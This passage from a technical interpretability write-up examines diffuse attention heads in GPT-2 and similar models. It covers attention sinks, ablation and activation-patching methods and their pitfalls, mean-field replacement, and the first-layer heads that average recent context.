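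But for GPT-2's last layer, this cancellation seems to come too late. Sun and colleagues measured the stream after each layer, while attention in the last layer reads the stream before that layer changes it. For cancellation to explain the even attention in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, the massive activations would have to be gone by the end of layer 46. But they also cite a finding by Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) that some values in GPT-2's penultimate layer reach 3,000. So the large values probably still exist when the last layer's heads compute their keys, and something else must make those heads less sensitive to them. Perhaps the heads' query biases don't align with the first token's key. Computing $\Delta_j$ for the last layer would test this.

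The evidence from models other than GPT-2 is mixed. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) describes a standard transformer in which attention entropy rises suddenly near the output as the sinks fade. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) divides the layers of language models into three phases: broad mixing, then a phase dominated by sinks, then refinement. The last phase starts when the massive activations end, but its heads attend sharply to particular positions, whereas attention in GPT-2 XL's last layer is diffuse. Massive activations also don't disappear in every model. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that they spike in the last layer of Gemma-7B.

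The retrained GPT-2 models give another reason not to equate large activations with sinks. Without layer normalization, the first token's vector in GPT-2 medium stays between about 300 and 500 in length at every layer. Yet *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* suggests that some preference for the first token may persist. If so, a sink can exist without an unusually long vector. The reverse seems to happen in GPT-2's last layer, where the vector is long but there isn't much of a sink.

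### What early heads do when a sink is available

Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 from scratch in which every head had an extra slot to attend to, with its own learned key and value. The slot belongs to no token, so a head can put its attention there from the first layer onward without the model having to build a sink first.

This model predicted text as well as an ordinary GPT-2 trained the same way, and it developed no massive activations. On sentences of 30 tokens, most of its attention went to the extra slots, including in the initial layers. But a model with a learned sink token at the start of every text still developed massive activations.

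At least some of the spread in GPT-2's early layers may come from heads that would put their weight in an empty slot if they had one. They don't, and the first token is not yet a good substitute, so the weight falls on ordinary words. This would fit the earlier observation that a flat pattern can come from a QK circuit that has learned very little.

The experiment can't show how much of the early spread has this origin. The two models learned different weights, so a head in one has no exact counterpart in the other. The published result is also an average over heads, which could hide a few that don't attend to the slot and keep averaging over the text. The slot's learned value also lets a head add a constant vector to the residual stream, so the slot was more than a place to discard attention. Slots with key and value fixed at zero did not prevent massive activations.

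### The over-mixing argument

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) explain the sink differently, by its effect on the whole model. They argue that sinks stop the vectors at different positions from becoming too alike. Each round of averaging pulls the vectors towards one another, and in a simplified transformer without MLPs or a residual stream, the differences between them shrink exponentially with depth. Real transformers resist this better, but it is still a risk in deep models and with long texts.

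To measure mixing, Barbero and colleagues ask how much a small change to the input at position *i* can alter the final vector at a later position *j*. They derive an upper limit:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}}\right\|\le C^{L}\sum_{\text{routes}}\ \prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\bar\alpha^{(\ell)}$$

*L* is the number of layers, and *C* limits how much any one layer can amplify a change. A route goes from *i* to *j* in *L* steps, one per layer, and each step either stays at the same position or moves to a later one. The factor $\bar\alpha^{(\ell)}$ is the total attention weight on the step across the heads in layer $\ell$, plus a fixed amount if the step stays at the same position.

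A sink lowers this limit because the first position can't receive information from later ones, so attention to it carries nothing from any other token. If every head gives 57% of its weight to the first token and divides the rest in the same proportions as before, a route that moves between positions once carries 43% as much as it would without the sink, and one that moves three times carries 8% as much.

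Barbero and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma-7B by changing one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracking the effect at other positions. When they removed the special marker at the start of the text, which serves as Gemma's sink, the change spread much further and attention became much smoother. But in another of their experiments, removing the marker from a small model that had always seen one in first place during training raised its prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The wider spread in Gemma may therefore be partly due to the model no longer working properly.

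Their training experiments avoid this problem. The models had about 120 million parameters and were trained on the same total amount of text, but with texts of different lengths. Models trained on 128-token texts had essentially no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many, and all reached similar losses. In the LLaMA 3.1 family, the proportion of heads that give the first token at least 80% of their attention rises with size, from 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model to 78% in the 405-billion-parameter one. The argument predicts both trends, although larger models differ in more than their tendency to over-mix.

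The argument is less informative about where in the network the sink should be missing. The limit multiplies one factor per layer and treats the first and last layers no differently from the middle ones. A model could satisfy it with sinks at the ends and broad attention in between. LLaMA 3.1 seems to lean that way. Barbero and colleagues found its middle layers much more active, meaning that the sink dominated fewer of their heads. GPT-2 XL has the reverse layout, so avoiding over-mixing can't by itself explain that layout.

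A layer without a sink does not necessarily mix too much. The limit is only an upper bound, and it assumes that attention patterns stay fixed when a word changes. Eight broad layers out of 48 may be harmless in GPT-2 XL, particularly at the start, where the tokens' vectors are still very different from one another. The argument still implies that changing one word should affect other positions more quickly in those eight layers than in the layers after them. Barbero and colleagues ran no experiments on GPT-2, so this prediction remains open.

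### Room to spread is not a function

Without a sink, a head can put more attention on the rest of the text, but this doesn't determine which tokens it attends to. In layer 0 of GPT-2 small, where the sink is weak, some heads attend only to the last few tokens, others attend almost evenly to the whole text, and L0H5 attends to duplicate tokens. All of these heads have a weak sink, so that can't explain why one head averages over the text and another doesn't.

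We can't tell from how widely a head spreads its attention whether later layers use the average it computes, or whether its weight falls on many words only because no sink was available to absorb it. Changing the head's output and measuring the effect on the model's predictions can distinguish the two cases.

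## What ablation and patching can show about a diffuse head

Ablation replaces a head's output with something that carries no information about the current text, then measures how much worse the model predicts. Activation patching replaces it with the head's output on a different, carefully chosen text. Both can show whether the rest of the model uses the head's output. But the standard versions suit heads that attend to one token, and several give misleading results for a head that averages over many tokens.

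### Zero, mean and resample ablation

We can write a head's output on a text $x$ as $h(x)=m+d(x)$, where $m$ is its average output over many texts and $d(x)$ is the part specific to $x$. Zero ablation sets the output to zero and lets the later layers run as usual, so it removes both parts. Mean ablation first calculates $m$ over a set of reference texts, then replaces the output with $m$, so it removes only $d(x)$. Resample ablation replaces the output with the head's output on another randomly chosen text, $x'$, so it keeps $m$ but replaces $d(x)$ with $d(x')$.

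$V$, the average squared length of $d(x)$, determines the average squared size of each disturbance, because $d$ averages to zero and the two texts are independent.

| Ablation | What later layers receive | Change to the head's output | Average squared size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | $-m-d(x)$ | $\lVert m\rVert^2+V$ |
| Mean | $m$ | $-d(x)$ | $V$ |
| Resample | $m+d(x')$ | $d(x')-d(x)$ | $2V$ |

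Averaging over many tokens shrinks the variance of a head's output but not its mean. Suppose the value vectors of all tokens share a constant part of length $\sigma$ and vary independently around it with variance $\sigma^2$. For a head that attends to one token, the expected squared change in output is $2\sigma^2$ under zero ablation and $\sigma^2$ under mean ablation. For a head with an effective token count of 100, these values are $1.01\sigma^2$ and $0.01\sigma^2$. So zero ablation of a diffuse head almost entirely tests its constant part. Tokens in a real text share a topic and a language, so they aren't independent and the text-specific part shrinks less than this, but the constant part is still likely to dominate.

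This matters because later layers may depend on the constant even though it carries no information about the input. Wang and colleagues decided against zero ablation on GPT-2 small partly because zero is an arbitrary value and later components might rely on a head's average output as a bias term. They also found that it gave noisy results.

A small example shows how far the verdicts can diverge. Suppose half of all texts are about baseball and half about cookery. A head writes two numbers: *a*, which is always 10, and *b*, which is 1 for baseball and −1 for cookery. Only two words can come next, and the logit of the right one exceeds that of the wrong one by

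$$0.3a+sb-2.5,$$

where *s* is 1 on baseball texts and −1 on cookery texts. With the head intact, this margin is always 3 + 1 − 2.5 = 1.5.

| Ablation | Margin | Accuracy | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 100% | 0 |
| Zero | −2.5 | 0% | 2.38 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 100% | 0.27 |
| Resample | 1.5 or −0.5, equally often | 50% | 0.39 |

Judged by accuracy, the head appears indispensable under zero ablation, useless under mean ablation, and important half the time under resample ablation. Its constant adds 3 to the margin, and its information about the topic adds 1. The average margin is 0.5 under both mean and resample ablation because the margin is linear in the head's output. The two methods give different averages only when the metric has a threshold, like accuracy, or curves, like the loss.

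Mean ablation also depends on which texts supply the mean. If the mean came from baseball texts alone, it would be (10, 1), and substituting it on another baseball text would change nothing. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because each of their sentences about Mary and John repeats one name, and an average over those would preserve the information that a name was repeated. Similarly, a test of whether a diffuse head summarises the current task needs a mean over many tasks, because a mean over prompts for one task would leave the summary in place.

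### How much of the damage is lost information

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways ablation can harm a prediction. Deletion removes information the model needed. Spoofing inserts misleading information, either by making the text look like a different one or by contradicting the outputs of other components. In the baseball example, resampling from a cookery text causes both deletion and spoofing.

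Their remedy is to substitute the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;a),\,M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M(x;a)$ is the prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. Li and Janson find $a^*$ by gradient descent, starting from the mean. A constant contains no information about the text, so any damage from zero, mean or resample ablation beyond the damage from $a^*$ must come from spoofing.

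They compared the methods on the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the same kind of two-name sentences as Wang and colleagues. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So even under mean ablation, about two thirds of a typical component's apparent importance came from the replacement value. These figures don't separate diffuse heads from sharp ones, but the calculation above suggests that the gap between zero and mean ablation should be especially large for diffuse heads.

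Making a diffuse head's attention pattern uniform, instead of replacing its output, would be a poor test of how much the model depends on the head. The head already averages almost evenly across positions, so its output would change little even if the model depended on it heavily.

### Activation patching and causal tracing

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe activation patching as three runs of the model.

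1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store the outputs of its components.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the prediction.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's output with the stored one.

If the third run gives "Paris" and the second doesn't, the patched component carries information that matters for the answer. A common score is the share of the lost logit difference that the patch restores:

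$$\text{effect}=\frac{LD_{\text{patched}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

*LD* is the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome". A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean prediction. Patching can also go the other way, inserting an output from the corrupted run into the clean one. This is resample ablation with a matched text instead of a random one.

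Causal tracing keeps the prompt's words but adds random noise to the embeddings of the important ones, then restores clean activations one place at a time. Zhang and Nanda used noise with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. When they restored the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers at a time in GPT-2 XL, noise gave a clear peak around layer 16 for factual prompts. Replacing the subject with another real one, as in the Colosseum prompt, made the peak two to five times lower.

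Adding noise to embeddings is particularly risky when studying early heads. When Zhang and Nanda added noise, L0H10 in GPT-2 small, the "fuzzy" duplicate-token head, appeared to make the model worse at choosing between two names. Wang and colleagues had found that the head helps, and replacing words instead of adding noise gave no sign of harm. Zhang and Nanda found that noise had largely abolished the attention pattern that makes the head useful. They suspect that noise affects early layers most because those layers receive the noised embeddings directly.

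Causal tracing was also run on the forty short GPT-2 XL prompts used earlier to locate diffuse attention, with noise added to one token in each prompt. Information from that token reached the final position at around layers 7 to 13 for memorised fragments, 15 to 22 for stock English phrases and 25 to 35 for facts. Most of this transfer therefore happens after the early diffuse layers. But the traces restored the whole residual stream at a position, not the output of one head, so they can't show which heads moved the information or what the early ones contributed.

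### Path patching

Patching a head changes everything downstream of it, so the result doesn't show which later component uses the head's output. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to test whether a head *h* affects a later head *r*.

1. They ran the model on an original sentence and on a second one with three unrelated names, and stored the activations of both.
2. They calculated what *r* would receive if *h* had its output from the second sentence while every other head kept its output from the original. The change could reach *r* through the residual stream and the MLPs, but not through other heads.
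3. They ran the original sentence with this altered input to *r*, let everything after *r* respond normally and measured the change in the logit difference.

The receiver can also be the final logits. Patching the direct path from each head to the logits showed that L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 favour the right name and that L10H7 and L11H10 work against it. Patching the paths into the first three heads' queries then identified four heads that determine where those three attend.

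Path patching is well suited to an early diffuse head, because many later components could use the head's output and its attention pattern doesn't indicate which one matters. In the last layer there are fewer paths to separate, because few components can use a head's output. However, Wang and colleagues count a path through MLPs as direct, so if an MLP converts a head's average into something useful, their version of path patching attributes the effect to the head without identifying the MLP.

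### Why changing one token misses an averaging head

Patching can find a head only if its output differs between the two prompts. Suppose token *k* changes and the attention pattern stays the same. In the first layer, ignoring layer normalization, the head's output at position *i* changes by

$$\Delta h_i=A_{ik}\,(v'_k-v_k),$$

where $v_k$ and $v'_k$ are the token's value vectors before and after, as the OV circuit writes them. If the head weights 50 tokens equally, its output moves by a fiftieth of the difference. A head with 97% of its weight on the changed token moves by 97% of it, which is 48.5 times as much.

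Changing more tokens has a larger effect on the head's output, but how much larger depends on whether the changes have anything in common. We can compare four cases in which each value vector varies by a typical length $\sigma$.

| Head and change to the prompt | Typical change in the head's output |
|---|---|
| 97% of weight on one token, which changes | 1.37σ |
| 50 equally weighted tokens, one changes | 0.03σ |
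| 50 equally weighted tokens, all change but the topic stays the same | 0.20σ |
| 50 equally weighted tokens, all change and the new topic shifts the average value by σ | 1.02σ |

The 50 differences mostly cancel when the topic stays the same, but a change of topic shifts all 50 in the same direction. The diffuse head then responds about 36 times as strongly as it did to a single new word.

Adding noise to one token doesn't avoid the dilution, because the head still gives that token's value vector a weight of only 1/50. Stronger noise can't compensate for the small weight, since layer normalization rescales the noised vector before the head uses it.

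There are exceptions, such as when the changed token has an unusually long value vector or attracts much more attention than the word it replaced. In later layers, earlier heads may also have copied information about the changed token to other positions. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, measured this in a ten-layer attention-only transformer trained on number sequences. They corrupted some of the numbers, then restored clean activations one position at a time. At layer 0, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of restoring an uncorrupted one. By layers 3 and 4, restoring the uncorrupted positions had the larger effect. An averaging head at that depth could pick up the change from many tokens at once, so the one-in-fifty figure is exact only for the first layer.

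Most published prompt pairs still have this limitation. Li and Janson note that the two texts in a pair typically have the same tokens at all but a few positions. This close match is useful because it keeps the patched output consistent with the rest of the model, but it also means that an averaging head produces almost the same output on both texts.

Even for sharp heads, detection depends on which tokens the experimenter changes. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second mention of the repeated name, they detected one of the three main heads that copy the right name to the output. When they changed the first mention and the other name, they detected all three with almost all their methods. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over heads. A diluted effect is unlikely to reach that threshold.

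### Prompt pairs that would work

A suitable pair of prompts for a diffuse head changes the whole context but keeps the last few tokens the same. For example, passages about baseball and caves can both end in "the bat", and English and French news reports can end in the same name and number. The prompts can also set different tasks. The correct completion is "bad" for "tall: short, fast: slow, good:" and "better" for "tall: taller, fast: faster, good:".

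The shared ending keeps the local part of each prompt fixed. At least in the first layer, a head that attends to the last two or three tokens has nearly the same input in both prompts, so a difference in a first-layer head's output must come from earlier tokens. The contexts should also have the same number of tokens, because GPT-2 adds a position vector to every token and a shift in position would change the average too.

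The experiment then runs both prompts and inserts the head's output from the French prompt into the English one at the positions of their shared ending. If the head passes on the language of the text, this should raise the probability of French words in general. The patch covers the whole ending because later heads could collect an early head's output from positions before the final token. It excludes the positions where the prompts differ because outputs from French text would conflict with what the rest of the model has computed for the English words there.

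Whole-context pairs are less specific than one-word pairs because two passages on different topics also differ in grammar, names and style. A sharp head that attends to one informative word will also respond to the change of passage. One control is to patch from a third passage that shares the first one's topic but none of its sentences. Another is to shuffle the words before the shared ending. A first-layer head that averages these words evenly should write almost the same vector after the shuffle, unlike a head that depends on their order.

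Because each prompt is ordinary text, this design also inserts an output that the head produces on real input, which noise and zero ablation may not do.

### Mean-field replacement

Mean ablation discards everything a head writes about the current text. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) construct a finer baseline in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. It keeps the part of the head's output that follows from which words the text contains and discards the part that depends on their order and context.

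For each head, they run the model over a corpus and record two averages. $W_{st}$ is the attention that a token of type *s* gives to type *t* when *t* is in its context, where a type is an entry in the vocabulary. $\mu_t$ is the average value vector of type *t*. For a new context *X* that ends in a token of type *s*, the predicted attention pattern and output are

$$\hat A_{st}=\frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t'\in X}W_{st'}},\qquad \hat z=\sum_{t\in X}\hat A_{st}\,\mu_t$$

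These formulas assume that each type occurs at most once, and a longer version handles repeats. If a context has three types with average attention of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, their predicted weights are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, whatever order the types appear in.

The mean-field deviation is one minus the cosine similarity between the head's real output *z* and the prediction:

$$D=1-\cos(z,\hat z)$$

It is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The difference between them has two parts:

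$$z-\hat z=\sum_{t}(A_{st}-\hat A_{st})\,\bar v_t+\sum_{t}\hat A_{st}\,(\bar v_t-\mu_t)$$

$A_{st}$ is the real attention to type *t* in this context, and $\bar v_t$ is its real value vector. The first sum comes from the head attending to different tokens than usual. The second comes from contextualised values, which differ from the tokens' average values. An induction head has a large first sum because it selects a token by what came before that token.

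A first-layer head that averages evenly should deviate very little from its mean field, because its attention hardly depends on content or order and its value vectors depend only on the token and its position. Replacing the head with its mean field would then change almost nothing, even if the model relied on the head heavily. If mean ablation hurts performance and mean-field replacement doesn't, the model is using the head's record of which words are present.

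Mean-field replacement works less well for a head that favours recent words, because it gives a word the same weight whether it is 4 or 400 tokens back. For a head whose attention fades over about fifty tokens, the replacement would also remove the preference for recent text.

A broad kernel doesn't guarantee a small deviation either. L0H11 in GPT-2 small has a nearly uniform kernel, yet it ranks tenth of 144 heads by average deviation, and more of its deviation comes from values than from attention. In the first layer, a given word's value vector can vary only with its position, so this head's output must depend noticeably on where words occur. Several heads that move position information also rank high. A low rank doesn't show that a head averages over many tokens. Adler and colleagues average a head's output over contexts before comparing it with the prediction, so even previous-token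 heads, which are very sharp, rank near the bottom.

### What mean-field replacement does to GPT-2

Adler and colleagues replaced every head in GPT-2 small with its mean field and measured the change in loss on four kinds of prompt. Induction prompts repeat part of a random string, so the next token is predictable from the first copy. Few-shot prompts give five examples of a task, such as antonyms or plurals, and a sixth item to complete. Natural prompts come from ordinary web text. Random prompts use the same strings as the induction prompts but stop before the repetition, so the next token is unpredictable.

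| Prompt class | Mean deviation | From unusual attention | From contextualised values | Loss change, mean field (nats) | Loss change, shuffled context (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.09 | +9.19 | +7.09 |
| Few-shot | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.13 | +9.90 | +5.86 |
| Natural | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.11 | +2.36 | +2.53 |
| Random | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.07 | −0.82 | +0.20 |

A loss increase of 9.19 nats means that the typical probability of the right token falls by a factor of about 10,000, and an increase of 2.36 nats means that it falls by a factor of about 11. So knowing which words are present is nearly useless for continuing a repeated string or working out a task from examples, at least when every head is limited to that information. Loss on ordinary text rises much less, and shuffling the context raises it by about as much as replacing the heads does.

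The few-shot result shows that the model needs more than averages over words to perform these tasks. This is compatible with the function-vector hypothesis if diffuse heads average vectors that earlier heads have already filled with information about each example. It would be a problem for a version of the hypothesis in which first-layer heads identify the task from word content alone and the later layers need no other attention. The experiment replaced all the heads together, so the loss can't be attributed to the diffuse ones. Replacing only the diffuse heads would be more informative.

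Loss fell on the random prompts, so GPT-2's normal attention made its predictions worse there than the mean field did. This result needs some caution because the averages come from ordinary text, and random strings are unlike anything in it. Adler and colleagues attribute the large deviation caused by unusual attention on these prompts to this mismatch. Natural and random prompts have the same mean deviation of 0.29 but very different changes in loss, so deviation alone doesn't show how much a head helps.

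### Early training

The same replacement gives a striking result early in training. Adler and colleagues applied it to three models from Pythia, a family whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. The models have 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, and Adler and colleagues tested 19 checkpoints of each.

Up to about step 100, replacing the heads changed the loss by no more than a few thousandths of a nat. The models' loss fell by more than three nats during this period, but nothing they had learned by then required attention to word order. The increase in loss from replacing the heads began to grow around step 128 and climbed steeply between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when induction heads form. The timing was the same in all three models, even though the largest has 75 times as many parameters as the smallest.

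Heads in these early checkpoints attend almost uniformly. At the start of training, a head's attention varied between types by a factor of about 1.5, which is what random weights produce. By the end, it varied by a factor of more than 20. Some heads' attention stayed nearly uniform, which supports the earlier suggestion that a flat pattern can mean that the QK circuit has learned very little. Those heads can still be useful, because the values they average can change a great deal while the attention pattern stays flat.

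Adler and colleagues replaced attention only at positions occupied by the 1,000 most common types, which make up 65% of the text. They got the same result with 4,000 types, or 80% of the text. They didn't run this test on GPT-2's own training, so it is still unknown whether GPT-2's diffuse heads are left over from a similar early stage.

### Off-distribution activations

The most general objection to ablation is that it puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. The resulting damage may then mean only that later layers can't handle an unfamiliar input. Zhang and Nanda object mainly to adding noise, but they apply the same objection to any ablation that gives the model or its layers abnormal inputs. They recommend replacing words in the prompt with similar words wherever possible, because both the original and the altered prompt are then ordinary text.

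For diffuse heads, the objection applies mostly to zero ablation. Their outputs vary little from text to text, so the mean is close to what the later layers usually receive, while zero may be far from anything they have received. Resample ablation uses a real output, but it may conflict with the outputs of the other heads. If ten heads indicate that a text is about baseball and one indicates cooking, the combination could be unusual even though each output is normal. Agreement between mean, resample and optimal ablation is therefore better evidence than a large effect from any one of them.

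### Self-repair by later components

Ablation can also understate a head's importance, because later components compensate. Wang and colleagues discovered this in GPT-2 small, where several "backup" heads copy the right name to the output only when the heads that usually do so are ablated. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traces 39% of the compensation to L10H7 and L11H10, the two heads that normally suppress the right name. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training, which might have explained the effect.

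Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured compensation for single heads on ordinary text. They compared the change in the right token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is the amount that the head's own output adds to that logit:

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair across several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and ablating a head sometimes raised the logit.

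Perhaps 30% of the effect comes from the final layer normalization and needs no other head or MLP. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream shorter, so normalization divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. If *S* and *S′* are the divisors before and after ablation, and nothing else changes, then

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

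If a head adds 0.5 to a logit of 15, and ablating it lowers the divisor by about 2%, so that *S*/*S′* is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The head's contribution then appears to be less than half its actual size. Zero ablation causes the worst distortion. In a last-layer head of Pythia-160M, it could raise the right token's logit even when the head had contributed positively to that logit.

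This measure of self-repair fits last-layer heads better than early ones. An early diffuse head may add almost nothing to the logits directly and still supply an average that dozens of later heads use. Its direct effect would then be near zero, and the formula would be of little use for measuring compensation. For both early and last-layer heads, one option is to hold the other components at their normal outputs while ablating the head, as path patching does for the heads it doesn't test. This measures what the head contributes when nothing can adapt to its absence, which is the relevant quantity for working out what the head does. An ordinary ablation instead measures how well the model performs without the head.

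### Several heads doing the same job

Ablating one head can understate its importance if a similar head remains, even when the remaining head doesn't change to compensate. In their review of ablation research, Kadem and Zheng (2026, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*) explain that if two components do the same job, removing either one has little effect, but removing both has a large effect. Diffuse heads seem especially prone to this problem because two heads that average the same 200 tokens start from the same inputs, while two sharp heads usually attend to different tokens.

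Researchers can address this by ablating similar heads as a group. The first eight layers of GPT-2 XL contain 200 heads, which form 19,900 pairs alone, so testing every combination isn't practical. Researchers would have to choose which heads to group beforehand, for example those with similar kernels and OV circuits. The groups may have to span several layers. When Garg and Beck ablated 4, 6 or all 8 heads in a single layer of their number-sequence model, accuracy averaged over the choice of layer stayed close to normal. The control group should contain the same number of sharp heads from the same layers. Otherwise the test repeats the weakness of the experiment on Qwen3-0.6B, where the high-entropy heads came mostly from the first layer and the random ones didn't.

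A group effect larger than the sum of the single effects would suggest redundancy, but it can have other causes. When Zhang and Nanda restored several adjacent MLP layers of GPT-2 XL together, the peak effect was typically at least 20% higher than the sum of the separate effects. They suggest that the layers may perform a step jointly, or that restoring them together stops corrupted information from passing between them.

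### The choice of metric

Probability is a poor metric when the corrupted prompt already makes the right answer unlikely. In one of Zhang and Nanda's tests, the right name had an average probability of 0.03 after corruption, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. The probability metric therefore missed L11H10, a head that makes the right name less likely, but the logit difference revealed it.

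Zhang and Nanda generally recommend the logit difference, partly because it ignores heads that raise the logits of all names equally, which doesn't help the model choose between Mary and John. But a head that averages over a text and passes on its topic or language would probably raise the logits of a whole class of words. If a diffuse head raises the logits of all French words by the same amount, removing it won't change the difference between two of them. A better measure for such a head is the total probability of French words compared with English ones, or the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's whole set of next-token probabilities has moved.

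## First-layer heads that average the last fifty tokens

The best-understood diffuse heads in GPT-2 are probably six in the first layer of GPT-2 small: L0H0, L0H2, L0H6, L0H8, L0H9 and L0H10. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, argues that together they write a single decaying average of the recent text into the residual stream, and that neurons in the first MLP respond to this average. Gibson bases almost the whole argument on the model's weights, separating position from content in the attention scores, replacing the softmax denominator with a constant, and then adding the six heads together.

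### Separating position from content

Of the four parts of a first-layer score, two contain the earlier token's position vector $p_j$ and two contain its embedding $e_j$. Grouping them this way gives the position and content factors directly from the weights:

$$\exp\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{8}\right)=\underbrace{\exp\left(\frac{(e_i+p_i)^TWp_j}{8}\right)}_{\text{position}}\times\underbrace{\exp\left(\frac{(e_i+p_i)^TWe_j}{8}\right)}_{\text{content}}$$

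For a given current token and position, the position factor depends only on where the earlier token is, and the content factor only on which token it is. If the position factor decays exponentially with a constant of 50 tokens, a token 35 back has about half the position factor of the current one, so it needs about twice the content factor to get the same weight.

Layer normalization makes this split only approximate, because it divides $e_j+p_j$ by the vector's length, which depends on both the token and the position. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, explains why the effect is limited. After roughly the first 100 positions, GPT-2's position vectors all have similar lengths. They are also nearly orthogonal to the token embeddings, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.15. By Pythagoras, a token embedding of length 3.5 plus a position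 vector of length 3.35 has a length of about 4.8 at any of these positions.

Token embeddings differ in length, however, so the divisor still varies by about 20% either way from token to token. Gibson handles this by approximating the key as

$$k_j\approx\frac{\sqrt{d}\,W_K(e_j+p_i)}{\lVert e_j+p_i\rVert}+\frac{\sqrt{d}\,W_K(p_j-p_i)}{\sqrt{\lVert p_j\rVert^2+C^2}}$$

where *d* is the stream width (768) and *C* is a typical embedding length. The first term treats the token as if it were at the current position *i*, so it depends only on the token. The second term corrects for the token's actual position, using one typical divisor for all tokens. That divisor is crude, but it applies only to the difference $p_j-p_i$, which is small for nearby tokens and zero for the current one. The approximation is therefore best where these heads put most of their weight. On 100 random web texts, it typically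 moved about 5% of the attention weight to the wrong positions.

With these keys, the attention weight is the positional kernel reweighted by content, as before:

$$A_{ij}\approx\frac{K_{ij}\,c_{ij}}{D_i},\qquad D_i=\sum_{m\le i}K_{im}\,c_{im}$$

The denominator $D_i$ is the only part that depends on the whole text.

### The twelve heads

The kernels and content factors together sort the twelve heads of the layer into groups.

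| Heads | Positional kernel | Effect of content | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 7 | About the last five tokens | Strong | Joining word pieces and common phrases |
| 0, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | Decays over about 50 tokens | Mostly weak | Averaging the recent text |
| 1 | Decays over a similar distance | Very strong for duplicates | Finding nearby duplicates |
| 5 | Nearly uniform | Very strong for duplicates | Finding duplicates anywhere |
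| 11 | Nearly uniform | Less clear | Uncertain, but similar to the averaging heads |

The six heads in the second row are contextual heads, which have broad kernels and depend only weakly on content. "The last fifty tokens" is shorthand for the decay constant of their kernels. An exponential kernel with that constant puts 63% of its weight on the last 50 tokens and 86% on the last 100, and has an effective token count of about 100.

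L0H10, the "fuzzy" duplicate-token head in Wang and colleagues' circuit, attends most to duplicates of the current token and fairly evenly to everything else, so it averages when there are no duplicates. L0H1 has a similar kernel but puts almost all its attention on duplicates, so it doesn't belong in this group of averaging heads.

### Why the denominator is nearly constant

The denominator $D_i$ is itself a kernel-weighted average, of the content factors of all the tokens so far, so the earlier variance formula applies to it. If the tokens are independent draws from one distribution, and their content factors have variance $\sigma_c^2$, then

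$$\mathrm{Var}(D_i)\approx\sigma_c^2\sum_jK_{ij}^2=\frac{\sigma_c^2}{N_i}$$

where $N_i$ is the effective token count. Suppose the content factors have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The denominator of a contextual head with a count of 100 then has a standard deviation of 0.05, or 5% of its mean. For a local head that averages five tokens, it is 0.22.

Two standard inequalities limit how often the denominator can stray from its mean by *t* or more. Chebyshev's needs only the variance, while Hoeffding's needs the range [*a*, *b*] of the content factors:

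$$\Pr\big(|D_i-\mathbb{E}D_i|\ge t\big)\le\frac{\sigma_c^2}{N_i\,t^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Pr\big(|D_i-\mathbb{E}D_i|\ge t\big)\le2\exp\left(-\frac{2N_i\,t^2}{(b-a)^2}\right)$$

If the factors in the example lie between 0 and 2, Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance that the contextual head's denominator is off by 50% or more to at most 1%, and Hoeffding's inequality limits it to less than 1 in 100,000. For the local head, Chebyshev's limit is 20%, and Hoeffding's is above 100% and therefore uninformative.

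How much a head's denominator fluctuates depends on $\sigma_c^2$ as well as on the breadth of its kernel. L0H6 and L0H9 have very similar kernels, but L0H9 treats most tokens alike, while L0H6 distinguishes stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") from other tokens. L0H6's denominator therefore fluctuates more.

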